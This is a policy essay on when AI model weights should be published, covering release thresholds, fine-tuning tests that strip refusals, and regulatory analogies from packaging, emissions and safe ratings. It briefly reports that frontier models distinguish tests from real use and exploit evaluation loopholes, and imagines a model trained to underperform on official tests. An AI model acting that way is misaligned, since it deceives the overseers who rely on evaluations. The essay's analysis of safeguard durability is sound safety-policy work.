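Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because a host's controls reduce some of the risk. Suppose that a model without refusals or filters gives usable answers to 40 of 100 dangerous questions, and that a host's filters stop three-quarters of those answers. A customer of the hosted service gets 10 usable answers, while someone who downloads the model and removes its refusals gets all 40. A regulator willing to tolerate 10 could allow hosting for models that score up to 40 without safeguards, but open release only for models that score up to 10. A patient attacker can get more answers past a real filter by rephrasing the question, but as long as the filter stops some answers, the threshold for open release would still be lower than the one for hosting.

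Publishing weights also exposes a model to every kind of attacker, because the developer cannot give a hospital access without also giving it to a weapons programme. A regulator can judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, but Tse and colleagues want open models judged by the greatest capability that a well-resourced team could draw out through fine-tuning.

Their framework also includes societal resilience, which can raise the threshold again. Defenders can run open models on their own machines to find and fix security flaws, and a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA can tolerate more biological knowledge in a model than one that doesn't. The same model may therefore be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another. This analysis is reasonable, but it is awkward to apply as a rule because published weights reach every country, including the least prepared. Tse and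 colleagues leave the final threshold to an overall judgement and don't quantify how much lower it should be.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. The file had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that gave no reason for the removal. Users had saved copies, but it is uncertain whether DeepSeek still considers itself bound by the policy.

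The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) reported that DeepSeek assigns a level separately in each area, regardless of a model's overall ranking. A model with unremarkable general scores could therefore reach the top level in biology alone. The levels depend on how a model compares with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. The table follows *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) and adds Liu's detail that committee approval applies from L2 upwards.

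| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, committee approval |

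DeepSeek takes its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from a general risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The analysis considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as Wei reported in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

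None of the press accounts mentions a test in which DeepSeek fine-tunes a model for harm. The tests they describe run without the service's outer filters but leave the model's trained refusals in place. That is a serious gap if refusals affect the scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of biology questions while it was still refusing them, and a company that took such a score as evidence of low capability would assign the model to L1.

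DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available mitigations reduce the risk enough. Liu reported that the company distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to. The distinction matters for a hosted model, but users can cheaply change a downloaded model's tendencies by fine-tuning it, so a developer should give those tendencies little weight when judging the risk of deliberate misuse of an open release.

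Two parts of the policy could still lead to a fine-tuning test. At L2, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that keep working after release, and ordinary refusals fail when someone tries to remove them. The red-line analysis also covers who might attack the model, and a realistic attacker would fine-tune it. But a company could satisfy both parts with written analysis alone, without fine-tuning the model.

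Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and it doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Each release would come with a summary of test results and the reasons for publishing. A summary may show that an analysis took place, but a regulator who wanted to know how the model behaved after 2,000 steps of hostile training would need the analysis itself.

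### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues account for tampering in their definition of a safe release. A model belongs in their green zone, which permits full publication, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and versions others may make from it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. A weak model can meet this condition even if its refusals are easy to remove.

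In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures. The developer may restrict access to vetted researchers, offer the model through its own service while it considers publishing the weights, or widen access in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, where a model has crossed a red line, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its weights are public, the developer can no longer suspend the release, and any response has to come from the people and organisations around the model.

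Safeguards become decisive in the yellow zone, because the identity checks and filters that let a host manage this level of risk don't apply to downloaded weights. Much then depends on whether safety training survives tampering, which is hard to predict. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report wider uncertainty in their estimates of the remaining risk than they would for a hosted model, and to take that uncertainty into account when deciding whether to release the weights.

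The framework describes a worst-case test as "a necessary step" for open release. Under its recommendations, evaluators should have full access to the weights and should try fine-tuning the model, merging it with another, compressing it and training a second model on its answers. Developers should test again after, for example, a material change to the training data, the model's tools or the way they plan to release it.

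This is much closer to a tamper-resistance requirement than DeepSeek's policy is, but it is voluntary guidance and sets neither a fine-tuning budget nor a pass mark. DeepSeek grades every model for loss of control, while Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. A rule modelled on their list would focus on misuse and accidents.

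### Tests before two releases

OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both run worst-case fine-tuning tests before publishing weights, and OpenAI's was harsher. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals, then trained the model to be as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cyberattack, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

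The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with open models, including a version of DeepSeek's R1. They concluded that it might add slightly to the biological ability already available from open models but did not substantially advance it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

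The comparison with existing open models was cautious because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other models. Even so, OpenAI noted in its model card that those models came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Retraining them too would probably have narrowed the gap.

In July 2026, Thinking Machines tested whether Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, knew about weapons and hacking and could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organisations had early access, and one, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines also tested copies of the models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These copies performed comparably to existing open-weight models on the company's weapons and hacking tests, and the company then released both models.

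Thinking Machines calls the fine-tuning an attempt to elicit worst-case capabilities, but describes only training for compliance. It doesn't mention further training in biology or hacking, which OpenAI did and an attacker with a good dataset could also do. The company also published no scores and did not name the open models it used for comparison, so readers can't tell how close the result was. This testing may have been enough for a model some way behind the frontier. Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

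The two companies also set different standards for release. OpenAI asked whether the retrained model reached a fixed level of danger and whether it went much beyond other open models. The case for releasing Inkling relied only on the comparison with other open models.

### Thresholds that rise with each release

Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense. If attackers can download an equally capable model today, blocking another one does little to stop them and deprives everyone else of its benefits. But the comparison changes whenever somebody publishes a stronger model.

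Under DeepSeek's levels, the least cautious developer can lower the requirements for everyone else. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 on an invented biology test with a maximum score of 100, and the best closed model scores 80. A new model that scores 60 is at L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If a careless competitor publishes a model that scores 65 before the analysis is finished, the new model drops to L1 and no longer needs one, although it is as dangerous as before. The upper boundary can also move. A model that scores 82 is at L3, but it drops to L2 if a closed developer reaches 90.

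Small increases have a similar effect. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add "material" risk. Suppose regulators treat a score up to three points above the best open model's as immaterial. Ten successive releases from different companies could each pass this test and together raise the best open score from 50 to 80. Tse and colleagues warn about such accumulation and recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend. 程 says that DeepSeek's evaluators have to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, but no account of the policy mentions a cumulative limit. A regulator could set one by comparing every release with the best open model as of a fixed date. In the example, the second release would then fail because it would be six points above the baseline.

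Two models with equal scores can also differ in how easily people can misuse them. A dangerous model that fits on one rented chip is available to far more people than one with the same score that needs 25. For this reason, Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A fair comparison would test both the new model and the old one with their safeguards removed, since the older model's safeguards may have been harder to remove.

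An absolute threshold stays the same when competitors release models. But somebody has to decide which test score indicates a real increase in the chance of an attack, and there is little evidence for any particular number. The threshold will also become outdated as society's defences improve or fall behind. And if a more dangerous model is already available, an absolute rule will sometimes block a release for very little gain in safety.

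Relative comparisons are best used to decide how much testing a model needs, while an absolute limit decides whether it is released. DeepSeek's policy works roughly this way at L2 and L3. Its weak point is L1, where a model can skip the red-line analysis if a more capable one is already public. That exemption is safe only as long as the strongest open model is well below the red line.

### When testers underestimate a model

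Any threshold depends on measuring a model's abilities correctly, and most errors are likely to make a model look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary tests, in which evaluators type questions and read the answers, give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Simulated tampering gives a better estimate. They also report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes the results of even a careful test harder to interpret.

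Suppose a model could score 65 on the invented biology test with good fine-tuning and a search tool, but the evaluators get it only to 45. They would place it at L1, below the strongest open model, when it belongs at L2. The mistake may go unnoticed until after release, when thousands of people have had a chance to improve the model with methods the evaluators never tried.

Relative thresholds can mislead when developers put unequal effort into testing the models they compare. A developer may spend a week testing its own model and then compare the result with a closed model's published score, which that model's owner spent months maximising. The new model will then look further behind the frontier than it is. Developers can address this by putting the same effort into every model in the comparison or, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, by putting more effort into the candidate than into the open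 models beside it. Evaluators can't fine-tune most closed models, so comparisons with the frontier will remain uneven, and a cautious developer would leave a wider margin.

### One model at each level

The same test can show when tamper resistance would determine whether a model is released. The strongest open model again scores 50 and the best closed one 80. Suppose the developer sets its red line at 70 and wants a five-point margin, so it won't release any model that an attacker could raise above 65. It has three candidates, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The "stripped" scores come from copies that testers have fine-tuned to comply and to do well at biology.

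| Model | Score with refusals | Score when stripped | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 35 | L1 |
| Birch | 4 | 72 | L2 |
| Cedar | 3 | 88 | L3 |

A few minutes of fine-tuning removes Alder's refusals, but this doesn't affect the decision, because even the fine-tuned copy is 30 points below the limit and less capable than a model anyone can already download. A rule that blocked Alder because its refusals are easy to remove would deprive the public of a useful model and prevent almost no harm.

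Birch is above the limit once its safeguards are stripped, so the developer tries to remove the dangerous ability. Alibaba and Tencent have announced something similar for cyberattack abilities, according to 观察者网. The developer first uses unlearning, which lowers Birch's score to 40 even when it answers every question. That score would make it an L1 model. But when testers fine-tune it on biology papers within the fine-tuning budget, the score returns to 70, so the release stays blocked. The developer then trains a new version from scratch on filtered data. Its score starts at 38 and rises only to 55 under the same attack, which is below the limit and puts it at L2. If it meets the other L2 conditions, the developer can publish it.

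Cedar scores below its red line only because it refuses. A test that removes the service's filters but leaves the weights unchanged gives a score of 3, which the developer could record as 67 points below the red line. After fine-tuning, Cedar scores 18 points above it. Cedar could be released only if its refusals survived every attack within the budget, and no published method has made refusals that durable.

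## Should the rule set a test result or prescribe a technique?

In the Birch example, the developer met its limit by training a new version on filtered data. A regulator could have ordered that filtering. It could also have set the limit and left the method to the developer, or required the developer to write and follow its own plan for controlling the danger.

### Three ways to write the rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish these approaches by the stage of a company's work they target. A performance standard targets the output, so the regulator sets the result and the company chooses how to reach it. A technique mandate, which they call technology-based regulation, targets the work itself. A management-based rule targets planning, so the company has to analyse its own hazards and write procedures to control them. The table shows how each might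 read for open weights, with rough judgements of its strengths and weaknesses.

| | Performance standard | Technique mandate | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The safeguard must survive budget B | The developer must filter training data for listed hazards | The developer must keep and follow a durability plan |
| Cost of checking | High, because skilled testers must attack every model | Low, because inspectors can rerun the filter | Moderate, because inspectors must judge plans and records |
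| Room for invention | Wide | Narrow | Wide |
| Risk of freezing a poor method | Low | High | Low |
| Risk of training to the test | High | Low, though a developer may filter only what is listed | Low, though the plan may become paperwork |

A filtering mandate is cheap to check because the filter is cheap to run, but it is harder to show that little dangerous text got past the filter. If an inspector reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds nothing dangerous, the true share is probably below one in 1,000, but a collection of 400 million documents could still contain 400,000 dangerous ones. Compliance also doesn't prove that the filter worked. OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss, for instance, was ineffective but might have satisfied a mandate that required only filtering.

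The mandate could also lock in a method that researchers soon improve on. A rule written in 2024 might have prescribed unlearning, which fine-tuning quickly reverses. One written in 2025 might have prescribed filtering whole documents, which Glarou and Jaggi's method surpassed a year later, at least in small models.

Performance standards avoid this problem, but how well they work depends largely on how precise they are. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) gives the example of plants growing beside a railway. A loose standard requires that they not become a fire hazard or block the view, while a tight one requires that they stay at least three feet from the track. The Centre for Future Generations' condition of "credible evidence" is loose, and a limit of 2,000 fine-tuning steps is tight. Under the loose version, neither the developer nor the regulator can be sure what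 counts as compliance. The tight version is clear, but a developer can meet it exactly and achieve little else.

Food safety rules are a model for the third approach. Since the 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each, keep records and correct any breach. The company chooses the limits, and government inspectors may read the records and take samples. An AI developer's plan might set similar checks on the training data, on the model after its first stage of training and on the final version before release. It matters whether the rule requires developers to follow their plans as well as write them. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that makes companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plan.

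In their analysis, performance standards suit cases where the regulator can measure results cheaply, and technique mandates suit industries whose companies work alike and whose technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds. Open-weight development looks like such a case, since its methods change every few months and passing a durability test proves little. But failing one is good evidence that the safeguards aren't durable, and it would be odd for a regulator to ignore that because the developer had followed its plan. At a minimum, a management-based rule for open weights needs to specify a test result that blocks release.

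This is an argument from theory. Coglianese and Nash looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of regulation and found none.

### Testing packages on children

American law has a working performance standard for a product that must resist tampering. Since the 1970s, aspirin, turpentine, furniture polish and many other household products have needed packaging that young children struggle to open. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* sets out a test for this packaging and bars the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, from prescribing specific designs.

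Testers give packages to 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, working in pairs, and ask them to open them. After five minutes an adult silently demonstrates how to open one, tells any children who haven't used their teeth that they may, and gives them all five more minutes. At least 85% of the children must be unable to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still not have opened it by the end. The package passes without further testing if no more than three of the 50 children open it in the first five minutes and no more than five open it overall. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes or 15 or more open it overall. For results in between, the testers add children in groups of 50, up to a total of 200.

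The package must also work for adults. At least 90 out of 100 people aged 50 to 70 must be able to open it within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical package within a minute.

Several features of the child-resistant packaging test would carry over to model weights. Testers first remove any outer wrapping that isn't part of the child-resistant design, much as model testers should remove a hosted service's filters. The demonstration corresponds to giving the attacking team every published method. The ten-minute limit corresponds to a fine-tuning budget, since resistance is finite in both cases.

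AI proposals most often lack the adult test. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) explains why this test matters for safety as well as convenience. The original adult panel was aged 18 to 45, yet between 22% and 64% of 800 people in that age group found packages that had passed the test difficult to use, depending on the type. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, and 42% of those gave difficulty as the reason. Users of open models behave similarly. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A safeguard that ruins ordinary use gives harmless users a reason to remove it and share the result. A durability rule should therefore also require the model to keep most of its general ability and remain open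 to legitimate fine-tuning.

The 80% pass mark for child-resistant packaging would be too low for model weights, because one team that removes a model's safeguards can publish the result for everyone, whereas a child who opens one bottle leaves the others shut. If ten independent teams each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. To bring that down to 20%, each team's chance would have to be about 2%.

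The commission announced its concerns about the test in January 1983 but did not replace the adult panel until July 1995, and it gave manufacturers until January 1998 to comply with the new test. A delay that long would matter more for AI models, because attacks on them improve within months, whereas four-year-olds are no better at opening bottles than they were 15 years earlier. A regulation could therefore fix the budget and the pass mark but let the testing body change the attacks without new rule-making.

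### Setting a standard before anyone can meet it

One objection to a performance standard is that no current safeguard would withstand an attack with a professional team's budget. Congress faced a similar objection in 1970, when it amended the Clean Air Act to require cars from the 1975 model year onwards to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits permitted. The purpose was to "force the state of the art", according to Leventhal (1973) in the appeals-court opinion *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*.

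The new limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone them by one year if manufacturers had tried in good faith and the technology wasn't available. Five manufacturers applied for the postponement in 1972. Of about 500 test cars, only one met both limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. The EPA refused, relying on a forecast that manufacturers could probably comply in time. The court sent the decision back to the agency.

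In April 1973 the agency granted the extra year. Its new decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), set interim national limits of 1.5 and 15 grams, about half what 1974 cars could emit. California's limits were stricter, at 0.9 and 9 grams. The EPA expected these to require catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, on all new passenger cars there. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so manufacturers could learn to mass-produce converters before needing them nationwide.

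The first generation of catalytic converters arrived in 1975. Congress changed the schedule in 1977, and EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change* records that new cars first met the amended standards in 1981. Legal pressure produced the technology, but years later than Congress had planned.

Developers of open models may face a harder problem than carmakers did. Carmakers had a prototype to improve, since a rudimentary catalytic converter existed by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. Casper and colleagues think that methods applied after pretraining may face fundamental limits in removing some kinds of knowledge. A regulator that sets a demanding budget would therefore be relying on a method that may never be invented.

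Waiting for that invention would also have different consequences for AI than for cars. The court judged that wrongly refusing a postponement was riskier than wrongly granting one, because a refusal could disrupt an industry on which 28% of American non-farm workers depended. Many AI developers, however, could still sell access to a hosted model while keeping its weights private. Polluting 1975 cars were eventually scrapped, whereas published weights can circulate indefinitely. The case for allowing release under a looser limit is therefore weaker for weights than it was for cars. A regulator also couldn't start with a single state, as with California, because weights published in one place are available everywhere.

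### Training to the test

Volkswagen later showed how badly an emissions standard can fail when the regulator relies on its own test. The company's diesel cars detected laboratory monitoring equipment and ran cleanly while connected to it, but on the road they emitted more than 40 times the legal limit (Coglianese and Nash, *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*). The law already banned such "defeat devices", yet the deception lasted nearly seven years. It led to a $14.7 billion judgment. Regulators discovered the deception only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015).

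The EPA had faced a similar case in the 1990s, when its test for truck engines covered more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Manufacturers built engines that passed the test but allegedly switched to a dirtier mode on long drives. They denied that the engines had defeat devices, and settled.

A dishonest AI developer could similarly rescale a model's weights to slow down the official fine-tuning attacks. It could also train the model to recognise the official questions and answer them badly.

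Honest companies can also design too narrowly for a test. Early American airbags met a standard that used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and they killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators now require dummies of several sizes. Defences trained against simulated attacks can likewise fail against attacks that weren't simulated. Publishing the exact attack list would encourage more defences like the tuned version of Booster, which held only against one weak attack.

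Outsiders could expose a bad safeguard much sooner than they exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because anyone can download the weights and attack them on the day of release. But the developer can't recall the weights by then, so before publication, testers need to use attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

Secret attacks can be unfair to developers, who can't prepare for a standard they don't know. Two companies with equally good safeguards might also get different results because one was tested with harder attacks. Failure can be very expensive if the only remedy is to retrain the model from scratch.

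As a compromise, the regulator could publish the budget, the kinds of attack, the scoring method and the pass mark, but withhold the datasets, settings and random seeds, much as students know the syllabus but not the exam questions. It could run the same attacks on an undefended model to check that they were neither too weak nor unusually severe, and disclose the attacks to the developer after the decision. It would also have to limit retests, because if a flawed model has a 10% chance of surviving one random selection of attacks, a developer with five independent attempts has a 41% chance of passing at least once.

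### A different mix for each hazard

Coglianese and Nash suggest that regulators might prefer to prescribe a design when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. Biological weapons come closest to meeting both conditions. Filtering whole scientific fields out of training data has produced the most durable safeguards against them so far, though only in small models and against attacks that used few resources.

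That evidence supports requiring developers of dangerous models to filter biology data, but not accepting the filter as proof of safety. The rule should also set a limit on what the model can do after fine-tuning within the budget. American rail regulation likewise requires passenger cars to have a structure designed to absorb the force of a crash, and also sets how much of the force the structure must absorb in tests.

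An "equivalency clause", which lets a company use another method if it can show a comparable result, would keep the filtering requirement from becoming obsolete. A developer could then use removable modules, or try teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, an approach that Casper and colleagues describe as promising but so far unreliable. The comparison with filtering would have to use unpublished attacks. Otherwise, a method tuned to the test could qualify as equivalent. Combining a filtering requirement with an equivalency clause might also suit chemical weapons, but there is less direct evidence for filtering there.

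For cyberattacks, a filtering mandate would be premature, because nobody has shown that a filter can separate offensive from defensive skills. A performance standard makes more sense. The developer would have to show that a copy of the model fine-tuned for hacking stays below a set level of ability, but could use any method to achieve that.

Filtering does little against harms that depend more on whether a model complies than on specialised knowledge, such as harassment and probably much manipulation. Every current model would fail a standard that required refusals to survive serious fine-tuning. For these harms, the evidence supports at most a management-based rule, which could require the developer to test how easily the harmful behaviour returns, record the result and explain why it still considers release acceptable.

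## What can the ratings of safes and smart cards teach?

Any safe can eventually be broken into, and so can a smart card in a well-equipped laboratory. Buyers therefore rely on ratings of how much effort an attack takes, which a fine-tuning budget must also express. Ratings for safes count minutes of work, and some give extra weight to tools that are noisy or hard to get. Smart-card ratings also score the attacker's skill and equipment.

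### Fifteen minutes on the door

American safes carry ratings under UL 687, a standard from the safety-testing organisation UL, and the class names describe the test. *What do safe ratings mean*, from the manufacturer Liberty Safe, explains that testers attack the door or front face of a TL-15 safe with tools for 15 minutes, and of a TL-30 safe for 30. "TR" adds cutting torches, "TX" adds explosives as well, and "X6" means that testers can attack any of the six sides. The last class listed on standards.ie, a shop for technical standards, is TXTL-60X6, which means that testers have an hour to attack any side with tools, torches and explosives.

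Testers can use hand tools, lock-picking tools, portable electric tools, carbide drills, cutting wheels, power saws and devices that apply pressure. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* defines entry for TL-15 and TL-30 safes as opening the door or making a six-square-inch hole through it. The minutes in a rating count only working time. According to Dean Safe, a dealer, testers stop the clock while they replace a broken drill bit, so a real burglary would take much longer. A fine-tuning budget counted in steps similarly leaves out preparation.

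Testers attack the door of an ordinary TL-15 safe but not the back. Its body must instead be built at least as strong as one inch of steel, according to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*. UL 687 therefore combines a performance standard for the door with a technique mandate for the rest, and the same mix would suit biological hazards in open models. The TL-15 class also shows the risk of narrow tests, since a burglar who cuts through the back avoids the part that testers attacked.

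### Extra points for noise

ESSA's *Burglary Standard Concepts*, a white paper on safe certification, describes four approaches to rating. A standard can prescribe the construction, measure how long a break-in takes, limit the tools, or estimate how likely a burglar is to use each tool given the noise, risk and knowledge involved. The European standard EN 1143-1 takes the last approach. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition of EN 1143-1, and CEN's later *EN 1143-1:2019* (2019) keeps the clauses on measuring time and calculating resistance.

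The standard measures resistance in units, using this formula:

resistance = (minutes of operating time × tool coefficient) + sum of basic values

The coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes detection more likely. It is 5 units per minute for small hand tools and 15 for the heaviest tools that testers may use on a safe. If testers use several tools, the highest coefficient applies to the whole operating time. The basic value is a fixed number for each tool that reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, transport and operate.

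Suppose testers use an electric hammer with a coefficient of 10, and the basic values of the hammer and its accessories total 30. In the first test, they take 8 minutes to make a hole wide enough for a block 125 millimetres across, which counts as partial access. In a second test, they take 14 minutes to make a hole wide enough for a block 350 millimetres across, which counts as complete access.

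partial access: 8 × 10 + 30 = 110 units

complete access: 14 × 10 + 30 = 170 units

Grade III requires 80 and 120 units, and grade IV requires 120 and 180, so this safe is grade III. The scale runs from grade 0, at 30 units for both, to grade X, at 900 and 1,350.

The smaller European hole has about three times the area of the American one, so the minutes in the two systems aren't comparable, even before the weighting. Similarly, token counts from different studies of data filtering aren't comparable.

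European testers receive the safe's technical drawings and may try exploratory attacks first. They must choose the tools and methods they think will give the lowest score, which is a good rule for testing models too. Testers may not pick the lock, because locks have a separate standard. According to the published text, results depend on the testing team's skill.

Insurers use the grades to decide how much a customer should keep in a safe. In the British figures that the Malaysian edition reprints, the recommended value for grade 6 is about 24 times that for grade 0. A regulator could similarly require more tamper resistance from a model that would be more dangerous without its safeguards.

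### How a smart card gets its rating

The chip in a bank card holds secret keys, and an attacker can take the card to a laboratory and work on it in private. That makes the chip a closer match for a downloaded model than a safe is.

Evaluators rate such cards under the Common Criteria, an international system for assessing the security of computer products. They look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, acting as an attacker of a stated strength, or "attack potential". Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out five levels of vulnerability analysis. The first two assume an attacker with Basic potential, and the next three assume Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High potential, in that order. At the lowest level, evaluators search public information for known flaws, while the higher levels require a structured analysis of the product's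 design. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the methodology in May.

Smart cards have their own scoring table. The French test laboratory CESTI LETI explained why in slides, noting that attacks on cards improve extremely quickly and that powerful ones aren't necessarily costly. Both points also apply to fine-tuning attacks. The table below condenses the version in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

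| Factor | Range | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | Layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information to secrets that a few individuals hold | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 cards to more than 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | None to several kinds of rare or very expensive machine | 0–7 | 0–8 |
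| Special test samples | None to samples that never leave the developer | 0–9 | None |

Evaluators give each attack two scores and add them. "Identification" covers working out the attack and demonstrating it, and produces a step-by-step script. "Exploitation" covers repeating the attack on another card, and ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this using the script. A total of 15 or less earns no rating, 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. The easiest successful attack determines the card's rating. An attack that is impractical, for example because it would take too long to be useful, counts as High.

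The American standard FIPS 140-3 covers devices that store and use cryptographic keys, and grades their physical security by how they respond to tampering. Level 1 requires only production-grade parts. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible traces. Level 3 also requires the device to erase its unprotected keys when someone opens its cover. Level 4 requires it to detect intrusion from any direction and to cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

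### Scoring an attack on a model

To apply the smart-card table to open weights, take an invented model called Rowan, which has 100 billion weights and learned no virology because its developer filtered the training data. A machine-learning engineer and a virologist rent a machine with eight high-end chips and spend three weeks gathering texts and finding training settings that work. Afterwards, a competent engineer can follow their script and repeat the training in less than a day.

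| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating the training | Downloading the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 | 0 |
| Expertise | Experts in two fields: 7 | Proficient: 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | 0 |
| Access | One free copy: 0 | One free copy: 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | 0 |
| Special test samples | None: 0 | Not scored | Not scored |
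| **Total** | **13** | **9** | **0** |

The two specialists can publish their retrained copy, and everyone else who wants the dangerous version can then download it and skip the training. The total is therefore 13, and Rowan gets no rating. If everyone had to repeat the training, the total would be 13 + 9 = 22, and Rowan would resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential.

ENISA has a rule for a similar case in smart cards, where a manufacturer puts the same secret master key in every card. Once an attacker has extracted the key from one card, the script for attacking the others can include it, so evaluators generally give no points for repeating the attack. A retrained copy of a model works like that master key. Running the copy still requires suitable hardware, but so does running the original.

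The equipment score is debatable. ENISA classes a single high-end graphics card as standard equipment, and anything that costs more than €200,000 to buy as "bespoke". An eight-chip machine may well cost more than that, but evaluators can reconsider the class if attackers can rent the equipment. Scoring it as bespoke would raise Rowan's first total from 22 to 26, which is Moderate. The second would rise from 13 to 15 and still receive no rating.

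An attack on ordinary refusals would score far lower. It takes minutes, a proficient user and standard equipment, for a total of 3.

Without points for repetition, even a very durable model couldn't rate highly on this scale. An attack that took more than four months, experts in several fields and several kinds of bespoke equipment would score 6 + 7 + 7 = 20, the top of the Basic band. Only an attack that depended on the developer's secrets, or one that evaluators judged impractical, could score higher. An attack by a professional team with about $1 million and three months, a demanding fine-tuning budget for a large model, would score about 17, so a model that resisted every easier attack would still be rated only Basic. A regulator who copied the smart-card bands and required a High rating would in effect be asking developers to show that no practical attack exists.

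The points also measure effort only roughly. Evaluators give the same 5 points for finding an attack in five weeks as in fifteen. They can use the total to rank attacks, but a regulator can't convert it into dollars or say that an attack scoring 20 is twice as hard as one scoring 10.

*Liaison Statement* (2026), from the international standards group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, reported in March that a draft attack-potential table for deep-learning image recognition was at an early stage. The group intends the table for uses such as face recognition and self-driving cars, though others may apply it elsewhere. The table will presumably deal more with fooling a system than with retraining one. The group was also studying whether AI fits the Common Criteria's idea of a product.

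### An attacker with unlimited time

A safe needs to resist attack only until somebody arrives. EN 1143-1 reflects this by requiring safes of grade III or above to have a cable hole or some other provision for connecting an alarm. Noise matters in its formula for the same reason. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on private hardware sets off no alarm, so a coefficient that measured only the risk of detection would be zero, leaving only the basic values, which cover obtaining the tools and knowing how to use them.

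ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, which covers larger security equipment, includes the attacker's "window of opportunity" among its factors. The smart-card guidance replaces this factor with the number of cards an attack needs and assumes the attacker can study them indefinitely.

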